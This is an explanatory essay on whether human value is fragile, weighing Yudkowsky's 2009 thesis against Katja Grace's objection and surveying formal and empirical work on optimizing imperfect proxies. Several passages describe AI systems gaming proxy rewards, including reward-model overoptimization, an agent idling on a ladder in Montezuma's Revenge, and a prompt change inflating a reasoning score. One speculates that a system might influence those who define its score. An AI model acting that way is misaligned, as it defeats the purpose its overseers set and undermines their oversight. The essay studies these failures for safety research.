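# Is Human Value Fragile? Yudkowsky's Thesis and Katja Grace's Challenge

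## What Yudkowsky claimed and what Grace disputes

Value fragility is the claim that a future optimized for slightly wrong values would be worth little by the right ones. It matters mainly in the debate over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. Developers will probably not give a very powerful AI system exactly the goals they intend, and if value is fragile, a near miss could cost almost as much as a wide one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, made the claim in January 2009 in a blog essay called *Value is Fragile*. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, credit him with introducing this use of the word "fragile". Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that his examples support something narrower. ("X-risk" is existential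 risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.)

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Suppose one such function captures what humans value. The system that developers build will act on some other function, called the proxy. To optimize is to search for outcomes that score highly on the proxy and bring them about. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches. A program choosing among four restaurants exerts very little, while the minds in Yudkowsky's essay rearrange everything within their reach.

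Grace describes the limiting case, utility maximization, as always doing whatever maximizes a particular utility function, given one's beliefs about the world. She points out that no physical system does this, because the computation is intractable, and she doubts that economic incentives will push AI systems all the way to it. In her objection to fragility, she sets that doubt aside and considers what would happen if the systems really did pursue goals.

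### The 2009 thesis

Yudkowsky wrote that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals here are roughly the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. He was answering an imagined cosmopolitan who would happily leave the galaxy to minds with nothing human about them, as long as those minds found their own goals absorbing.

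Yudkowsky would welcome a future civilization of beings who look nothing like him, enjoy pleasures he could not empathize with and trade in goods he could not imagine. But he denies that such a future would arrive by itself. He thinks a universe will fill with sentience, discovery and variety only if somebody values them. A paperclip maximizer, his stock example of a mind with alien goals, takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips and produces nothing else of interest.

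Yudkowsky supports the thesis with three thought experiments about imagined minds. The first has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time. The second has an almost complete specification of which feelings humans most enjoy, but not the idea that those feelings should be about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, without having done any of these things. The third has every human value except the value of conscious experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

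People tend to remember Yudkowsky's line "A single blow and all value shatters". He immediately adds that more than one kind of loss would destroy all value on its own, but not every loss would. He doesn't list the survivable losses or explain how to tell them apart from the fatal ones.

Yudkowsky's essay makes two claims, the second much stronger than the first. The first is that a future that inherits nothing from human values would be worthless to humans. Grace does not dispute this, and she says that developers still need to train AI systems on human values if they want systems that have them. The second claim, which she does dispute and which the thought experiments address, is that a mind with nearly all of human value could still produce a worthless future. Yudkowsky mostly states this conclusion rather than arguing for it, and he says that a proper defense would draw on three-quarters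 of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias.

### Why a lost value would stay lost

Yudkowsky argues that even a superintelligent mind would not see the endless repetition in the first thought experiment as a mistake to fix. It would judge any rewrite of its utility function by the function it already has. If that function gives no weight to novelty, a version of the mind that cared about novelty would score no better, and probably worse. Once the value has gone, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back".

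On Yudkowsky's account, a mind could succeed without boredom, even if boredom evolved in humans because it was useful. He separates instrumental values, which serve some further end, from terminal values, which a mind holds for their own sake. Exploration is instrumentally useful to almost any agent, but in humans evolution happened to turn it into a terminal craving for new experience. An agent without that craving would explore for as long as exploring helped it achieve its goals, then exploit the best option it had found.

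In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the point with a hypothetical superintelligence that cares only about eating tasty cheesecake and commands a billion galaxies. It might spend its first million years and the resources of one galaxy trying every plausible kind of cheesecake without repeating any. Once it expected negligible gain from further trials, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best kind it had found and eat only that forever. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it would have no reason to care.

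They also consider an AI that wants only titanium cubes and could redesign itself to pursue happiness. It correctly predicts that its happier self would be glad about the change. It also predicts that this self would make fewer cubes, so it declines.

This reasoning is hard to fault for an agent that actually maximizes a fixed utility function. It explains why any error, trivial or ruinous, would persist, but not which errors a mind will start with.

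### Omission and small perturbation

Grace's 2022 essay lists gaps in the usual case for existential risk from AI. That case uses the fragility of value to argue that an AI system with goals merely similar to human ones would create a future of virtually no value. She thinks Yudkowsky's examples cannot support this step. They show that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which she finds a weird thing to mean by "fragile".

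That kind of error is an omission. A small perturbation instead keeps every component of value but gets the components' weights or content slightly wrong. Grace expects small perturbations to be the relevant errors when developers train a system on a lot of data to imitate something, and she thinks the omission cases have little relevance to them.

Grace compares human values to human faces. One could just as well call faces fragile, she says, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But a machine-learning system trained on photographs doesn't leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory does. Grace shows eight portraits, which she says she did not cherry-pick, from a website of computer-generated faces. She reports that almost none of the faces there are blatantly abnormal in shape, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. On this view, leaving out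 boredom is the mistake of a person trying to write down human values from memory. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people held on to the conclusion after deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had changed the method. The analogy concerns producing typical faces, while Soares's reply depends on what happens when a system looks for the most face-like image it can find.

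Grace had already made the comparison in 2019, using nostrils instead of the nose, and at the time she doubted even that handwritten values must go badly wrong. She argued that in the standard stories, a writer spends an hour imagining how someone more ignorant would make mistakes, whereas a hundred people working for a hundred years on a detailed description might come pretty close. Those stories also assume, she said, that an AI takes over abruptly and its values are then fixed forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually while people can still modify them, a good deal depends on whether people correct them quickly enough.

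Her reading of the thought experiments is accurate. Winter Cross makes the same observation in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a plain-language companion to the 2026 paper, noting that Yudkowsky's examples all involve forgetting a dimension of value, while his thesis is more general. He did hold the more general view. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if one takes an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value of what the resulting AI creates "falls off rapidly". This is a claim about small perturbations, which the 2009 examples do not establish.

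The two kinds of error are harder to separate here than in the face analogy. One can describe the mind that enjoys feeling it has made discoveries as lacking a component of value, contact with reality, or equally well as having the component "discovery" with slightly wrong content, since it counts the feeling of discovery as discovery itself. The choice depends on how one divides value into components, and neither Yudkowsky nor Grace offers a rule for that.

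Grace also raises a related difficulty for the other side: she cannot describe a slight difference in utility functions that would be catastrophic. She considers a slightly different concept of justice, a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy, and an AI that observes human inaction, infers that people want everything kept as it is, and crushes all efforts at improvement. The last does sound like a disaster, though it is not obvious that the underlying error is slight. She treats her failure to find a better example as minor evidence, which seems right.

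Yudkowsky now leans on the thesis less than he did. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by Carlsmith, quotes a recent comment in which Yudkowsky explains that the 2025 book does not press the thesis very hard because, with current technology, "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects AI systems to get some parts of human value roughly right in familiar cases but to favor outcomes elsewhere that are far from what anyone hoped. He and Grace roughly agree that training is unlikely to produce a mind that values everything humans care about except one thing, but she thinks the result could be much better than that, while he thinks it will be worse.

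### How much difference is tolerable

Grace also makes an argument that does not depend on how AI systems learn. People probably differ in their values on reflection, meaning the values they would endorse after ideal information and thought. Human values therefore fill a region in the space of possible values. If an AI system's values lie inside that region, a future under its control should be no worse for you, in expectation, than one under the control of other humans.

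The region may be wide even for a single person. If you reflected under slightly different circumstances, you could plausibly end up with different values, so a slightly misaligned AI might have the same values as some version of you. Grace also describes a larger region around this one, containing agents whose values are not good enough by themselves but who behave acceptably because of incentives. Particularly evil people, similarly, mostly refrain from doing anything too objectionable because they would not benefit from it. She concedes that this outer region is probably smaller for more capable agents.

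Proving perfect alignment impossible would therefore not be enough to prove doom. Some distance from your own values has to be acceptable, and Grace says nobody knows how much.

The argument uses a future run on another person's values as its benchmark, so it is only as comforting as that future would be. Grace concedes that such a future might be a huge loss to you if your own values would produce something vastly better and you had otherwise expected some share of the future. She doubts that these conditions hold, and adds that anyone who thinks they do has more general problems to worry about than AI.

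Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously. The closest thing he has seen to a formal case for fragility relies on an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once something optimizes it. Two utility functions can agree closely over a restricted set of outcomes but diverge outside it. A powerful optimizer searches far outside that set, so the outcome that scores highest on one function may be no better than a random outcome on the other. This reasoning isn't specific to machines, and as stated it doesn't depend on how much the two functions differ, so it should apply to any two people whose values on reflection are not identical.

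Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating an optimal experience forever, or with a life of bliss inside a machine that simulates contact with the world. These are the values in Yudkowsky's first two thought experiments. If the friends would keep them on reflection, they are to Yudkowsky roughly what the paperclip maximizer is. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, have similar temperaments and even read similar blogs. Yet optimizing the first view without limit leads to a universe of bliss, while optimizing the second leads to an empty one. Carlsmith extends the argument to a single person who reads a book, or gets indigestion, and is never exactly the same again. He does not endorse that conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would produce something far better than paperclips,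 and he takes the absurdity as a reason to examine the premises more closely.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, distinguishes value fragility from what he calls extremely non-convergent reflection. Value fragility is the claim that when two agents' values on reflection differ slightly, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will be quite low in value by the other's. Extremely non-convergent reflection is a claim about how such differences arise, namely that agents with slightly different desires and convictions today will end up with at least somewhat different values after reflecting.

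Either claim can be true without the other. Values might be fragile, so that any remaining difference would be ruinous, yet people who start out far apart might all arrive at the same values. Or their values might stay different, and they might still be content with one another's ideal futures. You should expect someone else's optimal future to be worth little to you only if both claims hold. Carlsmith guesses that non-convergence is false for small variations on a single person. He also gives counterexamples to fragility as a universal rule, such as an agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist and will be perfectly satisfied with the future a paperclip maximizer builds.

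In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He says their reasoning would count against any descendants changed by culture or natural selection, including human ones. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay contains a partial answer. He accepts that values may change for the better, provided some criterion of improvement guides the change, and he locates that criterion in human brains. Descendants who revised their morals by standards inherited from us would then count as heirs, but Hanson's complaint still stands for those whose values simply drifted, since they would not.

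A defender of the thesis can respond to Carlsmith by modifying the commitments that produce the result, perhaps by limiting when the extreme form of Goodhart's law applies or by doubting that anything will optimize the future so intensely. They can also add an empirical claim, such as that humans converge closely enough on reflection for their remaining differences not to matter. Carlsmith calls robust convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He does not think either response is necessarily difficult to make.

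Both, however, may also apply to some AI systems. If reflection brings people with different starting points together, the question is how different those starting points can be, and Carlsmith is not sure that the personas of current AI systems fall far outside the human range. He grants the obvious reply that AIs differ from humans psychologically much more than humans differ from one another. That is a good reason to worry more about AIs than about other people. But the argument depends on the size of the difference, so a defender who relies on it has accepted Grace's question and needs to estimate how large an error, and of what kind, is compatible with a good future.

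## Which errors in a value system are costly

### What "slightly wrong" means

In response to Grace's 2019 argument, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that "slightly wrong" has no meaning until someone picks a distance measure, a rule for how far apart two value systems or two outcomes are. Outcomes that seem nearly identical to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and vice versa. Human value could therefore survive errors that look small to people and still be fragile to errors that are small by the network's measure. Wentworth added that value is fragile under many mathematically simple distance measures, and that nobody knows which measure is relevant.

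He thinks the relevant measure depends on the scenario. If one AI system quickly took control, what would matter is which outcomes that system treats as similar. If many companies ran competing AI systems, two futures might count as close when the companies in them were equally profitable, even if people fared very differently. (Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks fragility also depends on how the future is steered.)

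Wentworth illustrates the idea with a toy model in which the world moves a small distance d away from the best possible outcome. Near a smooth peak, the loss of value is roughly ½kd², where k measures how sharply value curves downward in that direction. A move of one unit loses 100 points if k is 200, but only a hundredth of a point if k is 0.02. A wrong proxy therefore does little harm if the world can change only in the flat directions, but it can do a lot if the world can also change in the steep ones and the proxy's best outcome lies a short way along one of them. Wentworth says the model has many problems. One limitation is that it describes only outcomes near the peak, while Yudkowsky's thought experiments concern outcomes far from it.

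Simple measures of the distance between two value systems can mislead even when both systems are fully written down. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) studies reward functions, which score the steps an AI system takes through its environment. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers enormously but leaves the system's preferences the same. Flipping every sign in a function whose rewards are all tiny reverses the preferences, even though the numbers barely change.

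They remove the differences that cannot affect which behavior scores higher, rescale both functions to a common size, and then measure the distance. They prove that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss and a large distance guarantees a large one. Any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors. This answers Wentworth's question for someone who can write down the true reward function and knows how the environment responds to actions, but nobody can yet write down that function for human values.

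### Errors everywhere and errors in one place

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers who replied to Grace's 2022 essay, describe a condition under which small errors really are harmless. Let U be the true utility function and U′ the proxy, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε on any outcome. Call the best outcome by the true function a, and the outcome that scores highest on the proxy b. Then:

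U(b) ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because b scores at least as high as a on the proxy. Optimizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε.

Suppose the true values run from 0 to 100 and ε is 3. The best outcome, worth 100, scores at least 97 on the proxy. An optimizer will choose something else only if it scores at least as high, and anything that scores 97 or more is worth at least 94, so the loss is at most 6. This holds however hard the optimizer searches, as long as the limit on the error covers every outcome the optimizer can reach.

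Now suppose there are a million possible outcomes, and the proxy gives one of them a score of 110 when it is worth 0. This adds only about a ten-thousandth of a point to the average error. But no other outcome can score more than 103, so the optimizer picks the worthless one and loses all 100 points. Testing the proxy on a thousand randomly chosen outcomes would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the fault.

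A low average error does not protect against bad outcomes unless the worst error is also limited. Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that uniformly small errors are fine, but they expect training to produce proxies that are nearly right in familiar cases and completely wrong in some others.

### Leaving a value out and adding a wrong one

Omitting a component of value can also break the 2ε bound, because the proxy is then wrong by however much that component matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when such an omission is disastrous. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only J < L of them. The attributes share resources, so lowering one always frees some for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

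Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could lower one of these attributes further, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

They acknowledge that this outcome might still be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing the proxy will eventually push utility below any level you name.

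Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can sum to at most 100. The best choice sets each at 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the floors are at zero and the proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Maximizing the proxy raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to zero, for a total of 14.1.

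Suppose instead that the proxy keeps all four attributes but gives the first two 10% too much weight and the others 10% too little. The total is then 19.9. With errors of 20%, it is still only about 0.4 points below the maximum, because the best outcome is on a smooth peak like the one in Wentworth's toy model. Omitting two attributes lowers the total by almost 6 points, and by much more if community well-being can fall far below zero.

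This supports Grace's distinction between omissions and small perturbations. The theorem assumes that J is smaller than L. If nothing is omitted, that assumption fails, and the system cannot lower any attribute without lowering its own score. But you can't tell from the theorem whether a proxy that measures engagement quality by counting clicks has omitted that quality.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps updating it can get steady improvements if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, whose meta-review (2020) records a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

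Stuart Armstrong, in *On the fragility of values*, compares omitting a value with adding a wrong one. He imagines a utility function equal to the smallest of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, so that a system cannot neglect any of them. If the programmers forget autonomy, a system that maximizes the other ninety-nine gains nothing by raising autonomy above zero, and the true utility is probably zero. If they instead include every value but add an unwanted term that varies between 0 and 1, the system will sacrifice at most one unit of true utility for it, because the term can never add more than that to the total. This is the 2ε bound with ε equal to 0.5, since adding a constant to the proxy changes no choices. Armstrong concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them, but reasonably robust once the full definition is in the utility function.

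A commenter objected that the world produces plenty of things nobody is maximizing, such as carbon dioxide. Armstrong replied that such by-products are rare, since the modern world mass-produces only a few of all possible molecules. The objection also applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which rules out useful by-products by assuming that increasing any attribute always uses up resources. If community well-being made people click on more ads, a system that maximized only revenue would preserve some of that well-being.

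Armstrong's result also depends, as he says, on one unit being a small amount. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case in which an apparently small addition is ruinous. The imaginary world has three states: a waiting state worth 0, an unpleasant means worth −1, and an end worth a large amount, say 100. The system must pass through the means to reach the end, and then returns to the waiting state. Suppose it has a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state at each step. It does best by continuing to pursue the end, which earns about 0.97 per step on average.

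If the proxy rewards the means with 5 instead of −1, pursuing the end earns about 1.03 per step on the proxy, but staying at the means forever earns 5. The system therefore stays there, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, if the end is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

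With an error of 6 points, the 2ε bound allows a loss of 12. The best and worst policies differ by only about 2 points per step, so the bound rules out no policy, even though the error is small relative to a reward of 100. The proxy omits nothing, and only one of its three rewards is wrong.

This is probably the best answer so far to Grace's difficulty in describing a slight difference in utility functions that would be catastrophic, though the theorem covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a system can rarely reach an end but can stay in a state that is only a means to it. They cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung of a ladder in the video game Montezuma's Revenge and stayed there instead of finishing the level.

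### Value as a product or a sum

The loss from a missing component also depends on how the components combine. If total value equals the smallest of a hundred components, as in Armstrong's example, one component at zero makes everything worthless. If total value is the sum of a hundred equal components, losing one removes 1% of it.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay about how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest multiplying the components of a future's value. For example, a future full of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. In their toy model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile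 is worth 0.48. More than half of all futures are worth less than 0.01, although the average factor is 0.5. In another of their examples, six factors average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021 because one of them is 0.03.

Most of these random draws represent large errors, since a typical factor falls halfway short. To model small errors, you can set the factors directly. One factor at zero still makes the whole future worthless. Five factors at 0.95 multiply to 0.77, which most people would probably accept, but fifty multiply to 0.08. So small shortfalls can together be disastrous if value is multiplicative and has many factors. The number of factors again depends on how you divide value.

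However, a slightly wrong proxy does not have to cause shortfalls in every factor. Suppose fifty factors share a fixed budget, and the proxy multiplies them together but gives half of them 10% too much weight and half 10% too little. The system will then spend 10% too much on the first half and 10% too little on the second, and the result is worth about 78% of the best possible. Because the proxy multiplies the factors, the system also has a strong reason to keep every one well above zero.

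Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the value of the future to a person's well-being. Someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression may be much closer in well-being to the median person than to the happiest people. A single flaw can therefore cause a large loss, but the person's life still has value. The comparison suggests that the components of value interact, but it doesn't show that one failure makes everything else worthless.

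The case for additive value is that many goods seem to count independently of one another. In a world with deep friendships but no art, the friendships still matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss views on which value is additive across space and time, so that each parcel of resources contributes separately to the total. On such a view, ruining one galaxy doesn't reduce the value of the others. This is less reassuring if a single flawed proxy governs everything, because the same mistake would then occur in every galaxy.

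They argue that these additive views are demanding for a different reason. The best uses of resources probably produce far more value than almost any others, so a civilization that uses its resources merely well would miss most of the value it could have achieved. They also count 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

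All these figures are shares of the best feasible future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that a future with a low share may still be wonderful in absolute terms. He and Moorhouse describe a future with a hundred billion people living at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, and animals suffer very little. In one illustration, they score this future at 0.0001 on a view that sets no upper limit on value, and at 0.8 on views that do.

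Grace suggested in 2019 that a future run by a somewhat misaligned AI might still look like a wondrous utopia to us, though not the best one imaginable. Such a future could achieve only a tiny share of the possible value. Yudkowsky's phrase "almost nothing of worth" could describe it only in comparison with the best feasible future. His thought experiments are about something much worse, such as a universe with nobody conscious in it.

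If the share is what counts, some uncomfortable comparisons follow. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that, if they are right, we should hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction over a guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. They add that it could still be wrong to choose such a gamble on other people's behalf.

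## What strong optimization does to an imperfect value

### The most face-like image

Soares answered Grace's comparison of values to faces: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When a commenter asked what he meant, he granted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but said that if you ask one for the most face-like thing possible, the result won't look much like a human face.

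The website Grace used makes its faces with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator scores a mixture of these images and real photographs on how real each one looks. The generator learns to get higher scores, while the discriminator learns to tell the two sources apart.

You get a typical face by feeding new random numbers into the finished generator. To get the image Soares had in mind, you would instead start with any image and keep adjusting its pixels directly to raise the discriminator's score. But the discriminator has only learned to separate photographs from the generator's attempts. Its scores for almost all other possible images are more or less accidental, and some of those images will probably score higher than every photograph. A commenter on Grace's 2019 essay had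 suggested the same test with cats, and quoted a report that a similar process, optimizing an image to make a network's neurons fire, produces noise and meaningless fine patterns. So Soares is probably right about the image.

A commenter called cfoster0 replied that nobody uses face generators this way. On a more natural reading, the most face-like image is the generator's most probable output. You can find it by setting all the random inputs to zero, and cfoster0 posted the result, a perfectly ordinary face. (Another commenter pointed out that the most probable input need not give the most probable image, but expected the argument to survive.)

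The rejoinder was that planning takes more than producing typical examples. The most probable essay won't be a really good one. To get a really good essay, you have to search for one that scores highly on quality, and your measure of quality has to stay accurate for the essays the search finds. A system that acts in the world likewise needs a way to score outcomes, since sampling typical futures would only give it typical futures.

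A defender of Grace's analogy answered that a planner could search for high-scoring plans among realistic ones. Some image generators do something similar, using a classifier to steer toward what the user asked for while the rest of the model keeps the image realistic. The critic accepted that this works for faces, which are common in the training data, but predicted that it would work badly, or not at all, if the model had been trained on every kind of image except faces. A planner aiming at superhuman success is in roughly that position, because it has no examples of such success to copy. Nobody in the discussion tested the prediction.

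Ronny Fernandez, who had asked Soares for his response, added that people are nearly perfect judges of whether a picture shows a face but can mistake an awful plan for a wonderful one. In a recorded conversation with Fernandez, Ege Erdil guessed that one or two in a million of the website's faces would look very unrealistic. That error rate hardly matters for portraits, but a single such mistake by a powerful AI system might be enough to cause a disaster.

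One commenter doubted that agents maximize their own scores. In their example, someone who wants a good relationship doesn't look for whatever would most strongly trigger their concept of an awesome relationship, and would avoid a plan to do so. Another guessed that an image optimized to excite a person's own face-recognition circuitry would look bizarre too. If so, human concepts have the same weakness as the discriminator, and people avoid trouble because they don't search for inputs that exploit it. The disagreement is then mostly about whether powerful AI systems would search for such inputs.

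### How a proxy and its target come apart

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified in 2018. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses their classification. The mildest kind, regressional Goodhart, occurs when the proxy equals the true value plus random noise. Selecting for a high score then also selects for noise. If the value and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an option that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better than average in expectation. Options with higher scores are still better on average, but by less than the difference in their scores.

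Extremal Goodhart, the extreme form that Carlsmith discusses, can make a higher score worse. As a system considers more outcomes, more of its top scorers are unfamiliar ones, where the proxy may be badly wrong. Suppose the true values of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the proxy is correct for 999 outcomes in every thousand. The remaining one is worthless, but the proxy gives it 110. A system looks at some number of random outcomes and picks the highest scorer:

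| Outcomes considered | Average proxy score of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 97 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 106 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 110 | almost 0 |

Searching harder helps at first, because the system finds better ordinary outcomes. Later it makes the result worse, because the system is likely to come across a worthless outcome, which it always picks over ordinary ones. The proxy is the same throughout, and its average error is only about a tenth of a point.

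### Experiments with learned reward models

Developers often train language models against a learned proxy for human judgment. They collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To measure how this goes wrong without paying for huge numbers of human judgments, Gao and his co-authors used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

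They optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes, step by step, to earn higher scores. Both methods produced the same pattern: the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score fitted the formula

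gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have shifted from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing divergence worked no better than stopping early. The researchers had expected a larger language model to over-optimize sooner, but gold scores for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring, though the comparison covered only two model sizes.

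Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found the same problem with these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Correcting for answer length, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much additional data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score they could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern held when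 they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

They also prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37%. The formula also suggests how hard to optimize: K should grow with the logarithm of the data, and going further risks over-optimization.

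The proxy in their proof gives each answer its expected true reward, given the data. An answer that no comparison covers therefore gets an average score instead of an accidental high one. Optimizing this proxy harder eventually stops helping, but in expectation it never does harm. Real reward models lack this guarantee. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, reduced the damage. According to the title of one of these studies, ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

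*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. The true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on whether optimization favors the behavior that the proxy overrates. In one case the paper reports, a prompt change raised a score for the quality of a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the expected wording, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

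These experiments count against the more optimistic reading of Grace's argument. The proxies learned from data, with no component of value left out by hand, and strong selection still made the results worse. But rating answers is very different from valuing futures. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the "ground truth" in the 2022 experiments is itself a reward model, so some of the apparent decline could come from the gold model's errors on strange answers. The proxies were also small by current standards, and nobody corrected them once optimization had started. A gold score has no natural zero at which an answer becomes worthless, so a falling score doesn't show whether a future would be slightly disappointing or empty of value.

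In other ways the experiments are too mild a test. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the language model might have written anyway, and an answer can't change who grades it, though a planner acting in the world might be able to. *The Veto Variable* suggests that the easiest way to get a high score could be to influence the people who define and enforce it, but presents this as its own inference, which the 2022 results do not establish.

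### Whether anything will search this hard

Turner, reviewing the debate over Grace's 2019 essay, argued that people were disputing an incomplete question. Fragility measures how much worse the outcome gets when you change the motivations of whoever is steering the future but keep the way of steering fixed. The same flawed values can be ruinous under one way of steering and tolerable under another.

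One of Turner's examples is a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from some top fraction of its options instead of taking the best. With the proxy in the table above, a quantilizer drawing from the top 10% of all outcomes would choose a worthless one 1% of the time. Its choices would be worth about 94 on average, however many outcomes there were. Two people who agree completely about human values may therefore disagree about whether value is fragile. One may say it is because they expect a single maximizer to take over, while the other says it isn't because they expect many limited AI systems with decent incentives.

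Wentworth wanted to define fragility without reference to a particular scenario, so that people could study it once and reuse the answer. He and Turner ended up with similar views of the problem. Each scenario makes some outcomes reachable, and the question is which errors in a utility function still leave its highest-ranked reachable outcome close to the best one under the true utility function. Turner liked this formulation but was unsure whether there were good theorems to find.

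Carlsmith thinks the case for fragility needs fairly extreme optimization. An AI with slightly odd concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty is a better test of this than one that wants paperclips, a goal so far from human values that even mild pursuit of it produces little that humans want. In ordinary situations, the slightly odd AI would mostly act like one with the right concepts, and their behavior would differ much only if they searched a wide range of options. He also doubts that every advanced agent will search that widely. An AI might care about how it acts as well as the outcome, or get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources.

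However, milder optimization can sacrifice some value. The critic in the discussion of faces argued that keeping a system close to familiar plans makes its plans more typical but worse, and that most good futures would look weird to us. The reply was that people imagine and plan for strange futures fairly easily, and that a system retrained on the results of its own plans could gradually do the same. How much would be lost depends on how value is distributed. In the table's example, the quantilizer gives up about 6 points out of 100. If, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, a few rare uses of resources are far better than all the others, the quantilizer would almost never find them.

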